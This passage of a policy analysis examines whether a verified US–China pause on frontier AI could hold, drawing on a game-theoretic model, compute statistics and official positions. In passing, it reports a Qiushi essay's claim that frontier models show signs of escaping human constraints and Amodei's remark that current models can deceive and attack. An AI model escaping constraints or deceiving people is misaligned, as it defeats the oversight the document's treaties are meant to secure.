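| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both countries would do better to race, which is worth 1.0, than to pay for the inspectors. Support for the pause ends earlier if the leader needs time to restart its programme, at month 14.8 if it needs one month and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

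A treaty that set one detection standard for its whole term would become inadequate sooner than its drafters expected. Inspectors who reliably found a breakout within ten months would be fast enough at the start. If the breakout began a year into the pause, the follower would have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors reported it. The standard would have to tighten as the pause went on, or the pause would have to end earlier.

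Plan A's full pause is meant to last five years, more than three times as long as the main example allows. That shortfall could matter a great deal. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause during which safety research continues cuts that to 27 per cent if it lasts 12 months and to 7 per cent if it lasts 24. However, these figures assume that the first country to reach the end of the takeoff also removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent.

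### What would buy more time, and what would cost it

If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough. The pause would then hold through month 31.8, and Gan's calculation stops there only because the planned 36-month pause would end before a new breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not start. These results are a good argument for funding verification research early. But a crude freeze would need cheap monitoring methods to hold for 30 months, and governments would still be developing those methods during the freeze.

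The two countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify this. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game, lowering it to 6.8 per cent. The pause is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, cheating is less tempting, and support lasts until month 25.5. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

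A pause between more evenly matched rivals would hold for less time. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, catches up in 4.4 months because its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The pause could never start at the original monitoring cost. It could start at half that cost, but Gan's formula implies that it would hold for only about five months.

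If developers have equal capability when a pause begins, any secret advance puts a cheater ahead at once. The pause could then hold only if a small lead were useless. Support for the pause would last until month 12.4 if a cheater needed a lead worth twelve months of full-speed progress, but it would never begin if six months were enough. This is a particular problem for Plan A, which would let other developers catch up with the leaders before the pause.

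### How much weight the date can bear

The payoffs are the weakest part of the game. Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the game's risks are much milder than those in the accompanying simulations. The game gives a completely different answer with the simulated risks, which are 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause. A government that discovered a breakout would rather do nothing than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter a breakout, however good the inspectors were. The threat would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough. Support would then last until month 10.4.

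Lower risks would not sustain the pause either. If full-speed development by the leader carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth less. Support would end almost immediately, or at month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. The figure of 18.9 months depends on values between these two cases, so it should not be used to set a treaty timetable.

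Even when the deterrence condition holds, a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would succeed 68 per cent of the time. It holds back only because it would lose so much if it failed. Ministers who had to defend the agreement at home would surely want better odds. To cut the success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need ln(10)/12 = 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the most that either country would accept. Even at that limit, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time.

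The leader could cheat too. Gan derives the follower's window from the growth of compute but assumes the leader's stays at 12 months throughout the pause. If the leader's window also shrinks as its compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, support for the pause ends at month 12.4. Support also depends on how much control each side could expect after an open race. If the leader could expect 55 per cent instead of 50, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to cheat, and support would end at month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would end at month 2.9.

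The pause may be less fragile than it looks here, because the analysis assumes that a temporary lead is worth having. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the end of the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The follower in this example therefore gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps to break into the leader's military networks.

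Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, and leaves out what inspections would reveal about a country's military. False alarms and exposed secrets would make agreement harder. But the game covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expected to renew the pause many times would have more to lose by cheating. Even where the model supports a pause, both countries might race because each expects the other to. Experts argue most about the speed of the takeoff, but it makes little difference to when support for a pause ends. If full-speed progress from an automated coder to AI better than human scientists in every field took 36 months instead of 18, support would end at month 19.1.

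### Stopping the growth of compute

The result depends on the assumed rate of compute growth. If compute doubled every three months, support would end at month 10.9. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year, well below the fourfold growth that Gan assumes. These quarterly additions had grown about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Solving Gan's equations again with a nine-month doubling time and the same initial lag and catch-up time moves the end of support to about month 27.

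A cap on chip production would go further. Gan doesn't simulate one, but the proof that the window must eventually become too short depends on research capacity continuing to grow. If capacity stopped growing and the other fitted numbers stayed the same, the same equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months on every date. The pause could then last as long as governments kept valuing it as they did at the start.

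Fewer new chips would also help when the pause ended, because less compute would be available for a sudden advance in AI. AI Futures Project warns that a long agreement builds up "dry tinder", compute that nobody has been allowed to use for making AI more capable, and that AI could then advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

But better algorithms would still shrink the window, and a cap would freeze each country's share of compute, leaving China with a small fraction of America's for as long as the cap lasted. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to agree to that without something in return. Letting China reach parity first would address that objection, but it would move the two countries towards the case in which the follower needs only 4.4 months.

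A register of every new chip might achieve part of the same effect with less disruption, because hospitals and banks could still use new chips. In the model, a cheating follower uses its whole research programme, which grows every month. With a reliable register, a secret programme could use only the chips its government had hidden beforehand, and that stock would not grow. A government might seize its declared chips and break out openly, but its rival would know straight away and would have almost the full catch-up time to respond.

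### How far behind is China?

The assumed lead of six months fits the record reasonably well. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 on its index of many benchmarks, with a range of four to fourteen months. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, the category in which Chinese developers are strongest, have been four months behind the best closed ones.

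Estimates of the lag depend on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figures are probably the better guide, because developers can't see the questions in advance. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag also depends on which American model a Chinese one is compared with. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models, and each gives a different lag.

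A small gap in benchmark scores can still mean a lag of several months, since a few points near the top of a benchmark can take months to gain. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and described it as largely closed, but for a pause the lag in time matters more than the gap in scores. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter.

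The compute gap is far wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output is thus under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and could be around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

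China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that its power boom could help narrow the gap with the US. For now, a lack of power is not holding China back. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined satellite images of one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computing equipment but has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, partly because Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of power.

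Foreign chips could change the balance much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI notes that this is generally legal under American rules, and its estimate of smuggling leaves these chips out. In October the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put the rented compute at about a million H100-equivalents this year, slightly more than Huawei's entire output. The same report put it at 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

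These figures suggest that the main example may overstate how long a pause could hold. Its follower does its own research at 13 per cent of the leader's pace, which corresponds to 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute if speed depends on the square root of compute, as Gan assumes. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, which would put its research at about 37 per cent of the American pace. Gan also tries followers at 27 and 42 per cent, and support ends at month 8.0 and month 2.5 respectively. The comparison is rough, since most chips in both countries serve customers and neither country runs all its research as one programme. Huawei's share of current production would imply a slower pace for China, because 4 per cent of the compute would give 20 per cent of the speed, and 1 per cent would give 10 per cent. The main example therefore fits a China that has relied on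 its own chips for several years better than it fits China today.

Gan's model can't determine whether export controls would make a pause more or less durable. In the model, a weaker follower takes longer to catch up, which seems to favour keeping Chinese compute scarce. Anthropic argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. But a wider lead could also raise the share of control the leader expects to win in a race, which would give the follower less reason to agree to a pause. Gan notes that these two effects would work against each other but doesn't link them in the model.

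Diffusion is the hardest input to check, because a lag of six or seven months is consistent with very different amounts of it. A follower that copies most of what it knows needs a year to overtake a halted leader, whereas one that keeps pace entirely through its own research needs six months, which is too short for a pause to begin at the original monitoring cost. American policy may soon provide some evidence. In *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, Parekh (2026) describes how the US government and American laboratories acted that month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. If Chinese models now fall much further behind, their developers probably relied heavily on American chips and models, though it would be difficult to separate the effect of losing the chips from that of losing distillation. If the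 lag hardly changes, Chinese developers were doing more of the work themselves than Gan assumes, and a paused United States would have closer to six months than twelve to respond to a breakout.

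## Are the United States, China and others willing to agree?

Gan's model assumes two governments that would each rather pause together than race. By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly stated that preference. President Trump rejects international rules for AI, though he has made narrow arrangements with China. President Xi asks for international rules but has not publicly offered to limit Chinese AI or to let foreign inspectors examine it. Britain is seeking agreement on principles. The leading American companies want regulation, and their critics suspect a commercial motive. These positions allow for agreement on warning lines and shared testing methods, but not yet on a limit on AI.

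### The United States

At the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management. Reports differ on what he rejected. According to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used White House press pool reports, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". A Turkish report, Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". The two words sound alike, so somebody probably misheard.

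A president who opposes strict regulation of any kind is unlikely to make American companies obey a limit, but one who opposes only global regulation could still make a deal with Beijing. The second reading better fits the conduct of his government, which held back several frontier models in the summer and negotiates with China directly.

The administration prefers voluntary promises at home. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A foreign government could not rely on such an accord, because the companies can abandon it without breaking the law.

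Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when armies use AI, a result of the Shenzhen trip that the administration presents as a major achievement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes one version of the promise in which humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another in which no "major military operation" starts without a human. A missile defence system that fires by itself at an incoming rocket would break the first version but probably not the second.

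Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more, but it is hard to verify. The same software can recommend a target to an officer or fire at it directly, and an inspector who saw it in peacetime would not learn which it would do in a war. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding also doesn't restrict what companies build.

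Four days before Bessent spoke, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new measures restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to such chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

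### China

According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi used the Shenzhen meeting to ask the United States and China to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it did not describe any safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on.

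In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China has made similar proposals for several years. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. These proposals give the United Nations a large role and promise developing countries better access to AI. They would help China set standards and win support from other countries without requiring it to give up any capability.

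Chinese official writing has become much blunter about the dangers of advanced AI. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

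Officials can infer from essays in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal, what they may safely say, although such essays are not negotiating positions. A Chinese diplomat who wanted to discuss loss of control could now cite the journal, which makes it harder to dismiss the subject as an American invention.

Xi also called AI an engine of growth, urged APEC members to use it to upgrade their industries, and offered $20 million to support APEC cooperation. BNN Bloomberg's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reported that he told the other leaders to keep trade and technology development open. Because China is under chip controls, its call for openness is also a demand to ease them, and any agreement that Beijing accepts will probably have to address chips.

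### Britain's compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

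Burnham's principle is close to what Xi and Bessent have both said, so neither China nor the United States would find it hard to sign. Disclosure and independent checks are more demanding. Trump might treat them as the global regulation he promised to stop, and Beijing might object to outsiders inside its laboratories. If Britain drops them to get signatures, the compact will contain no commitments that others can check.

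A compact could also come too late. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so if leaders signed late that year, AI might already have passed the threshold for automated research. It would be more useful for officials to start with the incident reports and have a common form ready by spring.

### What smaller states can give or withhold

Several of the countries that matter most to verification have no frontier developer. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If either country withheld its suppliers' records, inspectors would lose the cross-checks on chip production described earlier.

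Taiwan would be hard to include in an agreement. TSMC makes most of the leading American chips there, but Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced the same problem since the 1970s. It inspects Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. A chip inspectorate could use a similar arrangement.

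Countries that host data centres have a different kind of influence, because they can decide whether to let inspectors in. Chinese companies rent roughly as much computing power abroad as Huawei produces in a year, on the figures given earlier, so an agreement that opened only sites in China to inspectors would miss all of that rented computing power. A host government could instead refuse inspections to attract customers. Washington's new limits on remote access may persuade hosts to turn Chinese customers away, but those governments also learn from the limits that controls on compute mean lost business. A treaty would probably have to offer host countries something, such as guaranteed access to AI services.

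Small states can also do technical work that rivals would not trust each other to do. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed the Group of Scientific Experts that designed the test-ban network, and a Swedish seismologist chaired it for over a decade. Singapore or Switzerland could similarly host a laboratory, without waiting for a treaty, where American and Chinese engineers test each other's monitoring devices by attacking them.

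### What the companies propose

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking verification problems seriously.

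He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought extra time in 2023 would have been nearly useless, because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn from them. He believes one or two extra years before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

In the November essay, Amodei calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit includes the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help build the next. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He welcomes the incident hotline and repeats that the United States should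 seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei disputes the claim that China makes any slowdown impossible. He argues that America has other ways to restrain China and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He therefore also backs three bills on exports, including the Chip Security Act.

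If only American companies waited and Chinese companies lost no time, then on Lifland's projections the rule would use up two months of a roughly seven-month lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and three and a half to five months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models. By this rough estimate, Amodei is right that the United States could wait for a while without losing its lead, but a longer wait would need China's participation.

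OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even if a system is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Such a ceiling might appeal to China more than a speed limit, because the leader would have to stop first and the follower could catch up, whereas requiring everyone to wait the same time between models would keep the follower behind. An American government might like a ceiling less for the same reason.

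David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's biggest firms shape to their own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that evaluators and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now making.

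He is right about fixed costs. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $40 million would close. The usual remedy is an exemption. The thresholds in Anthropic's legislative proposal, for example, would spare a hospital adapting a small model. But safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter, so every exemption leaves some of that risk uncovered. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to write the exemptions carefully, but it has little bearing on whether the largest developers need rules.

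Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf wants regulation and agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Much of this objection would no longer apply if a government wrote the rules and chose the evaluators. Anthropic can still require redactions in what its evaluators publish.

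### Doubts about good faith

Chinese readers have also noticed the commercial motive. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the business interests and political considerations behind Amodei's June essay on AI policy, and describes a gap between technology companies' safety claims and their interests.

Anthropic's own record adds to this suspicion. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. The company also refuses to serve majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. The American executive who argues hardest for pacing also argues hardest for cutting off China's chips, so an official in Beijing may reasonably wonder whether pacing is meant to contain China.

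Verification proposals rest on "compute governance", the theory that whoever controls chips can control AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the same theory. China faced an embargo based partly on this theory before it heard proposals for inspections.

American doubts about China are at least as strong. An American negotiator will ask why a country that has received so many smuggled chips would declare every chip under a treaty. The smuggling did not break any promise China had made, but it will strongly influence Congress.

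### The leader's fear and the follower's

By agreeing to a pause, the United States would risk losing a lead that it believes protects it. Its officials cannot know beforehand whether China would use the pause to catch up in secret, and in Gan's model, the temptation to do so grows as compute increases.

China fears that an agreement would make its weakness permanent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent. It limited Japan's battleship tonnage to 60 per cent of America's or Britain's. Japan had wanted 70 per cent, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for less. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

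An AI treaty that froze current shares of compute would give China a far smaller fraction than Japan had. China might accept, instead of parity in chips, a cap on AI capability that both countries would eventually reach. But like parity, the cap would narrow the gap between the rivals and make a pause harder to sustain.

### When inspection itself is dangerous

Even governments that trusted each other's intentions would face a problem with monitoring. Two rivals could usually both save money by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security, and often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

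If inspectors need more access to detect cheating than the host can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides sincerely want one. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off between detection and the host's security in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

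Weapons inspections can give an enemy information that helps it bomb or overthrow a government, whether or not that government has forbidden weapons. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to look for such weapons, and some of those sites also housed the units that protected Saddam Hussein. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

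The United States and China have different AI secrets to protect. An American company would mainly worry about revealing its algorithms, while the Chinese government might care more about hiding the location and number of its chips. Trading one inspection for another could therefore hurt one side much more than the other, even though the exchange seems equal.

Gan's game includes a simple version of this trade-off, since monitoring lowers both countries' payoffs and they will accept only a limited amount. But Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring lowers payoffs by a fixed amount. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the harm depends on what a rival could do with the information, so it would be greatest in a crisis, when governments would also most want to monitor each other.

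Agreement can become possible in two ways. Better technology can reduce the access that inspectors need, and the neutral data centres and hashed records described earlier are attempts to bring it from 60 to below 40. A state can also raise the level of access it can accept above 40 by making itself less vulnerable. A country that kept its chips in hardened or widely separated sites would lose less by revealing their locations, though separating the sites would make each one easier to hide. The theory may also explain why the two governments began with an incident channel and a promise about military decisions, since neither requires letting inspectors into a building.

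### Do export controls help?

Fist and colleagues include extending the American lead among their low-regret policies, because it would allow more time to manage risks and increase American leverage. They also list verification technology for parties that distrust each other, so they see the two as compatible. Anthropic likewise argues that a well-defended lead in compute makes China more likely to engage on safety.

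The argument about time is the stronger of the two. A country that is a year ahead can spend three months on safety and remain ahead, but doing so would use up a three-month lead. The gap in chips may also widen. An analysis quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* forecasts that Huawei's total computing capacity will fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027.

The argument about leverage is flawed because export controls give Washington something to bargain with only if it might relax them. Amodei wants both coordination and unyielding export controls, which leaves China with little to gain from an agreement except safety. That may be enough if Chinese leaders believe what *Qiushi* printed. If they don't, the controls will slow China down without persuading it to negotiate.

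*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. Controls also encourage China to build a chip industry that foreigners cannot monitor. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind. Foreign suppliers' records will not reveal chips made entirely in China, so controls that slow China now could make an agreement harder to verify later.

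The controls probably do more to make restraint easier for the United States than to make China likely to exercise it. They would help a deal most if Washington said in advance which controls it would lift and what it would want in return.

### Is China racing?

Much of the American case against slowing down assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever gets there first will win everything. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, nobody should assume that Americans would still control it.

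Chinese policy gives some support to the sceptics. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI use by people and firms, including more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Xi's speech in Shenzhen also emphasised adoption. And China appears not to be buying every H200 chip it can get, as one might expect of a government staking everything on superintelligence.

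Chinese companies sound different from their government. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and Chinese developers have kept fairly close behind the American frontier. Several Chinese companies appear to be racing, while their government mainly wants the economic benefits. The government could change its mind quickly, and outsiders would see little sign of it for some months.

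If this is right, Beijing would give up little that it values by promising not to build superintelligence. But it would also see less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent something it had not planned to do.

### Acts that would show willingness

A government that intends to cheat can easily say it is willing to agree. Actions are better evidence of willingness when they would put such a government at a disadvantage, or when it could not easily reverse them.

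The United States and China could make a modest start by publishing one agreed text of the Shenzhen understanding in both languages. That would settle whether the promise covers every military decision or only major operations, and whether Beijing accepts Bessent's account. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended sharing AI research and creating a way to define urgent safety concerns. Once the two sides had a joint definition, an unannounced drill on the incident channel would show whether either had staffed the channel with competent people.

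Each government could show its willingness more convincingly by opening a building to the other's engineers and letting them attack a monitoring device on a rack of its own chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union let each other measure a nuclear explosion in 1988. The rack could run public code on public data to avoid exposing secrets. A government that refused even this would be unlikely to accept inspectors in a working data centre.

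The United States and China could also each show willingness by accepting limits at home. Congress could give the executive branch lasting authority over models that companies keep for internal use. Beijing already has ample power over its companies, so a new law there would be weaker evidence of willingness. It could instead publish a testing rule for open-weight models and publicly block a prominent release that failed. A Chinese company would then lose customers and prestige, and foreigners could see it happen.

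The clearest test of willingness would be a trade in which Washington licensed better chips and Beijing let inspectors count them and check what the chips were running. Each side would have to give up something it has so far defended. If the chips went to monitored sites with location checks, the United States could stop deliveries after a violation, though it could not recall chips already there. Weak demand for the H200 suggests Beijing would ask for a more advanced chip, but the administration has just tightened the rules.
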